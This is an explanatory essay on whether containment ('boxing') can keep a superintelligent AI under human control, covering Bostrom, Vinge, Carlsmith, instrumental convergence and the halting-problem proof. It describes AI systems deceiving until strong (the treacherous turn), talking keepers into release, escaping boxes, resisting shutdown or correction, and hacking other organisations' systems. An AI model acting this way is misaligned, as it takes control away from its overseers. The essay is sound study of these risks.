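# Whether containment can keep a superintelligent AI under human control

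## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Containment, also called boxing or isolation, is the proposal to keep such a system under human control by limiting what it can sense, reach or send. In the simplest version, the system runs on computers in a locked building with no outside network connection. Its only link to the world is a text terminal, where a person types a question and reads the reply. The people in the building hold the keys and can cut the power, while the system can only display text on a screen. The question is whether this arrangement leaves the people in control of what happens next.

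The people who control access to a contained AI may still not control its effects. They presumably built it to get something from it, and once they act on its answers, for example by synthesising a drug it designed or running a program it wrote, those answers have consequences outside the building that they may be unable to foresee. If they never act on its answers, the system is of no use to them. Some writers conclude, partly for this reason, that containment makes no difference, because people either secured control while they were building the system or lost it then. Others think a careful barrier could hold, or could hold for long enough to be worth having.

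### Terms

The usual definition of superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, nor does one that proves theorems no mathematician could prove but cannot negotiate. This breadth matters for containment because the domains include persuasion and computer security, and a barrier consists largely of people and computers.

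*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably to mean any barriers that stop a system from tampering with the tests and monitors around it, gaining resources or copying itself elsewhere. Some barriers are physical, such as walls and missing network cables. Others limit what the system knows, because its builders withhold facts about the world, the hardware or the people in charge. Limits on communication restrict the system's output, from open conversation down to a single yes or no.

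Any route by which the system's output can affect the world is a channel, and that includes a person who reads the output. A keeper, often called a gatekeeper, is a person with the power to release the system or to act on what it says. So the person at the terminal is a guard and a hole in the wall at once. The short definition of boxing on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, accordingly names two challenges, which are to stop the system from interacting with the world and to stop it from talking someone into letting it out. (The AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and another plays the keeper, test only the talking.)

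Control means people's lasting ability to stop, correct or replace a system. People who could switch a system off today, but by next year will depend on it too heavily to risk doing so, do not have control in this sense.

A friendly system has goals that lead it to do what people would endorse, even when nobody can stop it. An unfriendly system has goals that conflict with human interests, even if it bears no ill will. Describing a machine's goals doesn't require a theory of machine feelings. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) pointed out in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, whether or not they feel anything.

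*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The system in the locked building fits that definition only because the building confines it. Designers might instead try to make a system with no goals beyond answering questions. If the walls were removed, the designed oracle would go on answering questions, while the confined system might do anything its goals favoured.

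Finally, a decisive strategic advantage is enough of a lead in power to take over the world against all opposition. In John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom argues that people must have their methods of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have such an advantage and may be impossible to constrain.

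### Containment, shutdown and alignment

Bostrom treats control as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other interests. An AI project has two such problems. The sponsor needs the developers to carry out the sponsor's wishes, which is an old problem with familiar remedies, and the developers need the AI to carry out theirs, which is a new one. Bostrom thinks watching how the AI behaves will not solve the new problem, because a system might behave well while it is weak or watched, then act against people once it can succeed. He calls this the treacherous turn. The remaining methods are of two kinds, capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at.

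A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, lists the capability control methods with their drawbacks:

- Boxing cuts down the interaction between the system and the outside world. The system must interact with somebody to be useful, though, and small interactions are hard to eliminate.
- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays. Designers might offer rewards that the system cannot forge for itself, or make it discount the future so steeply that no long plan is worth the short-term risk of detection. An odd relative, "anthropic capture", relies on the system suspecting that it lives in a simulation and behaving as the simulators would wish.
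- Stunting holds down the system's abilities or the information it gets. A stunted system may be too weak to be worth having, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little.
- Tripwires are tests that the system does not know about. If it crosses some boundary, the test triggers a shutdown.

The locked building combines boxing with the part of stunting that withholds information. When people argue about containment they usually mean that combination.

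The companion guide *Superintelligence 14* gives four more methods, all for motivation selection. Direct specification means working out what people value and writing it into the system, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were supposed to do; both steps look hard. Domesticity gives the system goals that reach only a small part of the world, and the designed oracle is an example. Indirect normativity means that the designers specify a procedure for finding out what people value and leave the system to carry it out. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already decent, perhaps an emulated human brain, and makes it more intelligent, so it is open only to those who can build such a mind.

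Bostrom asks which set of methods suits the situation, not which single method is best. Domesticity and a physical box go together well, since the system could not get out and would not aim to. But the families of methods fail in different ways, because a box has to withstand whatever the system tries, while motivation selection, if it works, keeps the system from trying.

Alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit what people want, is roughly what was earlier called motivation selection. A system could be aligned but out of control if it were friendly and nobody could switch it off, or under control but not aligned if it were unfriendly and held behind a barrier. Corrigibility concerns a system's motives but also preserves control. Babcock and colleagues describe it as programming a system to help its creators find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. They pair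 it with value learning, in which a system learns what humans value and furthers it, and they think a system with both properties would not need a box. They see containment as a tool for testing and developing such systems, because developers are unlikely to get the properties right on the first attempt, but not as a long-term solution.

Shutdown is also different from containment, though reviews of Bostrom's book show how easily people confuse the two. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, complained that Bostrom gives too little thought to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the machine. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument about correction, saying that people will reprogram an AI if they dislike what it does and that he found it hard to imagine engineers building one that nobody could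 alter.

Containment restricts a system while it runs, whereas shutdown stops it from running. Pulling the plug works if the system is still only on the machines that lose power, and containment is meant to keep it there. Somebody must also decide to pull the plug, and people who are pleased with their oracle's answers have no reason to do so. Clegg's power station example therefore shows that people can stop a contained machine, which hardly anyone disputes, but not whether they would know when to stop it.

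### From Wiener to Vinge

People have worried about controlling AI since the field began. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) puts this passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, attacked the popular assumption that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they made it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he cited draughts programs that learned from their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. This evidence was modest, but his argument depended only on a machine being faster than a human, not cleverer. He allowed that people may eventually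 be able to understand anything a machine does, but said they may still not understand it before the machine has finished.

Wiener compared a machine's owners to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so that the patient cannot stand. The owners may have a working off switch, but without timely information about what the machine is doing, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Later writers would call this factory "unfriendly", a term that does not imply ill will. Wiener's conclusion was about purposes rather than barriers. If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in once they have started it, they had better be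 quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He added that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two are not completely compatible.

Good was more optimistic. In the 1962 essay he expected "futuristic oracles", machines that would design better machines, and guessed 1978 as the date. He thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. He worried that rival machines might come into conflict, but he did not discuss whether the United Nations could control its own machine.

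Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in a book excerpt on Gizmodo, noted that people who quote the passage often omit both this condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

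The proviso is strange because the instructions for controlling the machine are to come from the machine itself, so it must already be docile before anyone asks for them. A machine that was not docile could also produce instructions, and people would need some way to tell which kind of machine they were dealing with.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the explicit case against containment at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He was responding to Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, who had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called this proposal Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical".

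Vinge offered a thought experiment about physical confinement. You are locked in your house with a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of your masters' time, and you have nearly four months to prepare for a question that a master spends ten seconds typing. Vinge called a mind that is human in quality and only faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human mind in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and he doubted that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce any human insight.

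The experiment shows how much a prisoner might achieve through speed alone. It assumes, among other things, that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters keep reading and following the advice. Vinge argued separately against confinement by built-in rules. Rules strict enough to be safe, he said, would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous design.

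Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would inevitably arrive if it was possible at all, but that people could still influence its arrival. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote. He compared the arrival to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

### The main claim

Vinge thought that confinement will not work and that initial conditions might. Together, these views come close to the claim at issue, which is that by the time a superintelligence exists, earlier choices have already settled whether humans keep control, whatever containment they use.

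"Earlier choices" must mean choices about the system itself, such as what goals it gets and whether anyone builds it. If the phrase included the design of the box, the claim would be empty, since people would build the box first. The claim allows for a good outcome, because the choices may have been good ones and a friendly system might leave people able to stop or correct it. It is also stronger than the view of Babcock and colleagues that containment is not a long-term solution. Someone who thinks a well-made barrier has a one-in-five chance of preserving human control over a superintelligence rejects the claim, even if they would never advise relying on the barrier.

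Whether it is true depends on the answers to these questions:

- Would an unfriendly superintelligence have both a reason to escape human control and the means to do it?
- Is there a proof that containment must fail, and does it apply to machines that people could actually build?
- Can people get anything useful out of an isolated system without opening a channel that it could use against them?
- Can human keepers reliably refuse to release it?
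- Do physics, mathematics or computation set limits that hold for any intelligence, and could a barrier rest on them?
- How long would containment have to last, and could people undo an escape?
- Would developers keep a superintelligence isolated when they and their rivals stand to gain from connecting it?
- If the system is friendly, does anything remain for people to decide at the end, such as a single veto over its plans?

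## The argument that control is settled when the system is built

### The case in its holders' words

Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the main claim in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate would likewise depend on what a superintelligence did. In his view, people have the advantage of building it, but they probably get only one attempt. Once an unfriendly superintelligence existed, "our fate would be sealed", because it would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

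Bostrom applied this only to unfriendly systems, and a page later he said that many of the book's points were probably wrong. In a chapter on how to give a machine values, he argued that people have to act early. A system that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent something as complicated as human happiness, so its programmers cannot make it pursue happiness. A superintelligent system could represent happiness, but it may resist attempts to change its motives. The programmers therefore have to give the system its values between these two stages. Bostrom put the deadline at the point where the system can "reflect on its own agency", which may come well before superintelligence. He did not think a barrier could replace this work, and called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure".

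Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that an AI with no effect on the world is "safe but useless", and that people give up the safety when they start to use it (*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They think a sufficiently intelligent AI could probably persuade even a paranoid keeper to let it out, but they say their argument doesn't depend on that. They think developers could in principle align an AI, but could not box an unaligned one and still get good results from it.

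Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the containment guidelines, goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), concluding that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He thinks designers probably have to shape a system's motives before they deploy it, but he doesn't expect that to succeed completely either. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself, so his conclusion is less informative about milder systems. He also reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary, but he cites Bostrom's book for this, so the two are not independent evidence.

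Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, reached a similar view. In August 2025 he told an industry conference that companies would fail if they tried to keep people dominant and AI systems submissive. "They're going to be much smarter than us," he said, as Egan reported in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He thought such systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He expected any intelligent system to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. A year later, according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he warned that subgoals could make an AI want to get rid of people even without a bad actor.

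Hinton proposes building something like a maternal instinct into AI, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admits he doesn't know how to do this technically. In August 2026 he again rejected the idea of keeping control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape", but said people might still manage to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

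Hinton has not given up on barriers, though. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian in October 2026. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton and hundreds of other scientists signed a letter on the day the interview appeared. The letter called for a global body that would write standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. Signing it is consistent with his remark, because someone who believes a takeover would be irreversible has good reason to want a barrier that makes one less likely.

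### Six premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but their reasons fit together as follows:

1. A superintelligence is either friendly or unfriendly.
2. If it is friendly, people don't need a box.
3. If it is unfriendly, it wants to be free of human correction.
4. If people get any use out of it, it has a channel to the world.
5. An unfriendly superintelligence can turn that channel into power over people.
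6. People cannot undo its escape.

If all six claims are true, containment is unnecessary for one kind of system and useless for the other, so who ends up in control depends on which kind people built.

The claim that no box can work covers every box that anyone might ever design. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky objects to other people's claims of this form about friendly AI because a single counterexample would refute them. The argument partly avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the box works. Premise 4 covers any box whose contents people use, and premise 5 covers any channel, even one cautious person reading a screen. These two premises, and premise 6 on undoing an escape, need their own evidence because premises 1 to 3 are about what kinds of system could exist and what they would want.

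### Three versions of the conclusion

People who accept something like this argument draw conclusions of quite different strength:

- Nothing that people do after building the system matters, so the chance of keeping control is the same with a box as without one.
- Containment delays the loss of control but cannot prevent it.
- Control is settled only if the system gains a decisive strategic advantage.

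The main claim is that nothing done after the system is built affects whether humans can control it. Bostrom's description of capability control as temporary commits him only to the weaker claim that it delays a loss of control, although his preface sounds like the stronger one. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) also argue that confinement provides only a delay, because even a team that successfully confined a superintelligence would probably have rivals close behind, who might be less careful. They also doubt that human intelligence would prevail in a contest with superhuman intelligence, but still recommend confinement as an extra precaution while developers work on a safe system.

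That recommendation makes sense only if the extra time is useful. If a box contains a system for two years and the developers use that time to build a friendly one, the box has changed who is in control. So a person cannot consistently say that containment provides useful time and that nothing done after a system is built matters.

The version about decisive strategic advantage is weaker still, and it fits Danaher's summary for IEET, in which a superintelligence only *could* have such an advantage. This version leaves premise 5 open, because if the superintelligence has no such advantage, other people with other machines might still stop it after it has left the box.

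### Between friendly and unfriendly

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue against the hope that greater intelligence brings better morals, which would make any superintelligence friendly. They say that intelligence and motivation can vary independently, because a search for the best means can serve any end, and that it is easy to find people who are intelligent but immoral, or unintelligent but decent. If they are right, builders cannot make a system friendly just by making it more capable.

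The opposite worry about premise 1 is that it leaves out systems that are neither friendly nor unfriendly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. As he notes, it has an undesirable goal and so counts as misaligned, but nobody would expect it to cause a catastrophe.

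Yampolskiy responds to the idea that friendliness comes in degrees by arguing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where existential impacts are possible. A system's impact grows with its capability, he argues, so flaws that people would tolerate in an ordinary machine become intolerable. Some flaws do become more dangerous in this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Thorstad quotes, imagines a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The goal is admirable except for what it leaves out, and the omission becomes lethal once the system has enough power. Other flaws may stay minor, since the tea system would probably just make too much tea even if it had the same power. Yampolskiy's argument works only if most flaws are like the one in Russell's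 example, and nobody knows whether they are.

A defender could also make premise 1 true by definition, calling a system unfriendly whenever people would not accept what it did with unlimited power. The tea system might then count as unfriendly, but premise 3 would have to hold for it too. The objection would apply just as strongly there, because it is hard to see why a mild enthusiasm for tea should make a system want to escape correction.

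People may also not know which kind of system they have. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Gordon Worley's formulation of the alignment problem, which requires an AI to learn a human's values and the human to know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. An AI could share the human's values while the human still doubted it, and a human in doubt has a reason to want a box as insurance. The reply is that not knowing the system's goals doesn't change them, and that insurance is worthless if it fails in the case it covers. This is a good reply if the box is practically certain to fail against an unfriendly system. But if the box would usually but not always fail, using it is still reasonable when nothing better is available.

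The problem with premise 2, that a friendly system needs no box, is that it is about safety, while the main claim is about control. People can be safe with a friendly system that they have no power to stop. In Hinton's comparison, a baby influences its mother through her instincts but cannot replace her. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his idea was "the wrong way to frame it", because nobody should have to give up human dignity and agency. Someone could share her objection and still agree that the maternal AI would be safe.

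A friendly system might also keep its makers' mistakes. Hinton expects that most AIs with a maternal instinct would not want to lose it, because without it they might let people die. The same reasoning leads Bostrom to expect unfriendly systems to protect their goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine with their own values, including their acceptance of slavery. They suggest having the machine work out what people would value if they were wiser and knew more. Neither difficulty shows that containment would work, since what a friendly system would let people correct still depends on the goals its builders gave it. But they mean that a system needs much more than good intentions to count as "friendly" in premise 2.

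### What a system wants and what it can get

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and includes containment. The essay centers on the idea that behavior depends on both, just as a prisoner who wants to leave may stay because the guards are alert and the food is decent. Carlsmith thinks the debate has focused on extreme cases, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or a barrier that holds however bad the AI's motives are. Societies reduce theft with milder forms of both kinds of control, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

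Carlsmith argues that an AI needs several features before it will seek power in the way people fear. It has to make plans, act on them, and consider plans that involve going rogue. It also has to care about what happens in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may have no time to benefit from stolen computing power. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents with most of these features because they are useful, but he thinks people could get a lot of valuable work from systems that lack them.

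Carlsmith argues that even an agent with all the features will rebel only if it prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative. That depends on how satisfied the agent already is, how much it would gain from success, how much it objects to the steps involved, how bad failure would be, and how likely it is to succeed. He gives the example of an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system.

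A box can deter an unfriendly system from trying to escape without being escape-proof or making the system any friendlier. Suppose the system rates its present situation at 80, a successful escape at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, and has no scruples about how it escapes. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 0.8, so a box that lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.6 would deter it. Making the system more content has a similar effect. If it rated its present situation at 97, it would not gain from trying even with a 0.95 chance of success.

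Carlsmith also sees how a defender of the main claim would reply. Suppose the chance of success is 0.999. Now the system should try unless it already rates its situation at 99.9 or more, so nearly any unsatisfied wish is enough. Its scruples matter less too, because a system with many routes to power can look for one that its scruples happen to permit. If its designers have forbidden it to lie, it may find a way to mislead people that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. (Carlsmith adds that if designers could give a system a long list of real inhibitions, against manipulation, hacking and so on, it might find very few routes open.)

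The reply therefore assumes a system that can take power easily, which Carlsmith finds plausible if progress is very rapid, but not at all obvious. Earlier AI systems would have changed the world before the first superintelligence arrived. They might have improved computer security, they might be helping to monitor the superintelligence, and rival projects might have systems nearly as capable. But people would then depend on those other systems. The monitoring systems might collude with the superintelligence, or several systems might stop cooperating with people at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks AI development is heading for what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which humans stay in power only through some combination of AIs choosing not to seek it and active efforts to restrict them, so barriers would still matter.

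### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

The usual reason for premise 3 is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom illustrate this with a machine that aims only to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. It would seek the resources people live on, realise that people wanted to keep them, and therefore treat people as a threat.

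Thorstad argues that this conflates three claims. He accepts the first, that certain means, such as power, would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would pursue those means. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world "rather unappealing".

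Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to support convergence with mathematics. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well in future across the goals the agent might have.

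In one of their examples, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. If shutdown is worth 3 to it and no other state is worth more than 2, it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in the right-hand room makes the agent go there instead. Because the rooms offer more possible futures than shutdown, more ways of shuffling the values lead away from shutdown than towards it. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice allows all the futures that another does, after some relabelling, and others as well, it is the better choice under most shufflings.

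Thorstad answers by varying the same example. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent moves about for ever, counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there, and people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that is absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. He also notes that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about shuffled versions of those values don't show what it will do.

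These objections seem right about the theorem, which cannot show what values training will produce. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. That is true, but it has less force here because premise 3 is only about freedom from correction. A superintelligence that prevented anyone from switching it off and then left people alone would already have ended human control over it. Even without counting states, there is a simple reason to expect systems to resist correction. A system that aims at some outcome will usually expect less of that outcome if people replace its aim. The exceptions are systems whose goals include accepting correction and systems that care too little about the future to mind.

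The dispute over the wider claim is about whether AI systems would have scruples. Thorstad thinks modern language models have a good grasp of morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. The answer shows that the model could predict what people would think of the plan, which counts against the old idea that a machine would take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a system hiding harmful aims until it could act on them would give the same answer. Egan reports that in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that some of their AI systems had hacked into other organisations' systems. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called these systems amoral rather than evil and said they were just trying to complete their goals. They pursued a useful means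 to those goals at other people's expense, so moral understanding is evidently not enough to prevent that, but nothing they did resembled a bid for permanent power.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a shorter objection in 2016, in reply to a four-step argument by Yudkowsky. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since no creature is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky would need to show a real chance that AIs would be *dangerously* un-nice. Caplan granted such a chance, but only because governments might build such AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which part Caplan doubted: that a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would be dangerous if it were more intelligent than people, that it would become so intelligent, or that anyone would build one by accident. A reader noted that Caplan had already accepted Yudkowsky's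 step about paperclips, which suggested that such accidents could happen fairly easily.

Another reader gave each of the four steps even odds, multiplied them to get about 6 percent, and decided there was probably nothing to worry about. Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, says that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science" in an interview. The reader's multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, but in the argument against containment they are not, because the easier it is for a system to take power, the less it has to want power. If premise 5 is true in its strongest form, premise 3 requires only the weak convergence that Thorstad accepts, some unsatisfied goal, and no firm scruples, whereas if taking power is difficult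 and dangerous, premise 3 requires a system with strong ambitions. A box that makes escape less certain therefore weakens both premises.

### When a box makes things worse

Even a box that would usually fail can greatly reduce the risk of an unfriendly superintelligence getting free. Suppose a project has a 0.6 chance of building a friendly superintelligence and a 0.4 chance of building an unfriendly one, which its box has a 0.3 chance of holding for good. The box lowers that risk from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28.

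But developers who trust the box may spend less time on the system's goals, or go ahead with a design they would otherwise have abandoned. Suppose the chance of friendliness falls to 0.5. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, which is still lower than with no box. If the chance falls to 0.4, the risk is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, and the project would have been safer without the box. In general, if *p* is the original chance of friendliness and *b* is the chance that the box holds, the box increases the overall risk once friendliness falls below (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With these numbers the limit is about 0.43.

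| Chance that the box holds | Risk if friendliness stays at 0.6 | Box does harm if friendliness falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.396 | 0.596 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 |

If a box has a 1 in 20 chance of holding, carelessness about the system's goals cancels the box's benefit once it lowers the chance of friendliness by just over two percentage points. If the box is at least as likely to hold as the system was to be friendly without a box, no amount of carelessness can leave the project worse off than it was without one.

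The numbers are invented, and the effect on friendliness could go the other way. If developers used the box for testing, as Babcock and colleagues recommend, and this raised the chance of friendliness to 0.7, the risk would fall to 0.21. Someone who accepts the main claim, however, thinks the box has no chance of holding, so it offers no protection to offset even slight carelessness. They would have to show that the chance is zero, or very close to it, before asking a project with no better safeguard to do without a box.

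## Whether containment has been proved impossible

A mathematical proof could establish that every possible box must fail, which no number of failed boxes could do, and some people think such a proof exists. In a preprint called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out. They published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The Max Planck Society presented the result to the public in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is sound, but its conclusion is much narrower than either title suggests.

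### The halting problem

The proof relies on a result from the 1930s about computer programs. A program run on a given input either stops eventually or runs for ever. A program that adds up a list of numbers stops at the end of the list, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches zero never stops. The halting problem is to find a single method that can correctly determine, in a finite time, which will happen for any program and any input.

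You can run the program to see whether it stops, but this gives you an answer only if it does. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never.

Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose an infallible predictor exists. Then someone could write a program, Contrary, that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite. It runs for ever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the predictor isn't infallible. A faster computer would not help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on speed.

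In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the predictor to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the entry predicts.

Contrary defeats only the predictor it runs. A different predictor might get Contrary right, but a similar program could be written to defeat that one too. So the proof shows that every predictor fails on some program, but it doesn't rule out people predicting a great many programs correctly.

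### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R*. It takes the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. They then describe two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people and FALSE if it would not. Control(*R*, *D*) consults Harm, then blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE. Control is no use without Harm, so the question is whether anyone could write Harm. The proof that nobody can goes like this:

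1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and suppose you want to know whether *T* stops on *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if that ever finishes, carries out some action that harms people.
3. Running *T* harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. Harm would therefore return TRUE for HaltHarm exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
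5. Anyone who had Harm could use it in this way to solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nobody can solve it, so nobody can write Harm.

To get from there to containment, the paper assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, that the state of the world may include any program as input, and that the machine can take at least one harmful action. The paper concludes that the containment problem is "incomputable".

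This establishes that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The 2021 journal version comes close to saying so. The preprint called containment impossible, but the journal version refers to "total containment" and adds that the corollary rules out a single algorithm that works for arbitrary cases. It also allows that people might be able to reduce the error rate to any level above zero.

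The theorem can't be about one machine in one situation. For a single program with a single input, a correct procedure always exists, because either the procedure that just prints TRUE or the one that just prints FALSE is right, even if nobody knows which. A problem can be undecidable only when one procedure has to cover infinitely many cases.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that the result covers containment even in general. He questions the use of Rice's theorem (1953), which extends Turing's result to any property of what a program computes, unless every program has the property or none does. Fox argues that containment also depends on how a program computes. For example, two programs might give identical answers while one briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties,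 so Fox considers the undecidability of containment unproved.

This is right about Rice's theorem, but HaltHarm doesn't depend on that theorem, and a similar construction would probably work for Fox's definition too. He still expects containment to be undecidable, because people playing an AI have talked human keepers into releasing them. That is evidence about the keepers and has little to do with computability.

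### Checkers that may refuse

Harm must never pass a harmful program or reject a harmless one. People who want to prevent a catastrophe need only the first requirement. They could use a checker that answers either "proved harmless" or "don't know", and run only the programs it proves harmless. If its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is right, it never passes a harmful program. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker.

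*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives an example of a program that such a checker could clear. The program prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes.

A program that is hard to clear need not be much longer. Suppose it tries one set of whole numbers after another in some equation, and harms people if it ever finds a solution. If the equation is *x*² + *y*² = 3, the checker can clear the program, because the only squares small enough are 0 and 1, and no two of those add up to 3. For *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 42, nobody knew whether a solution existed until 2019, when the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one with 17-digit numbers. Anyone who had cleared that program after watching it search harmlessly for years would have been wrong, because it would eventually have found a solution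 and harmed people.

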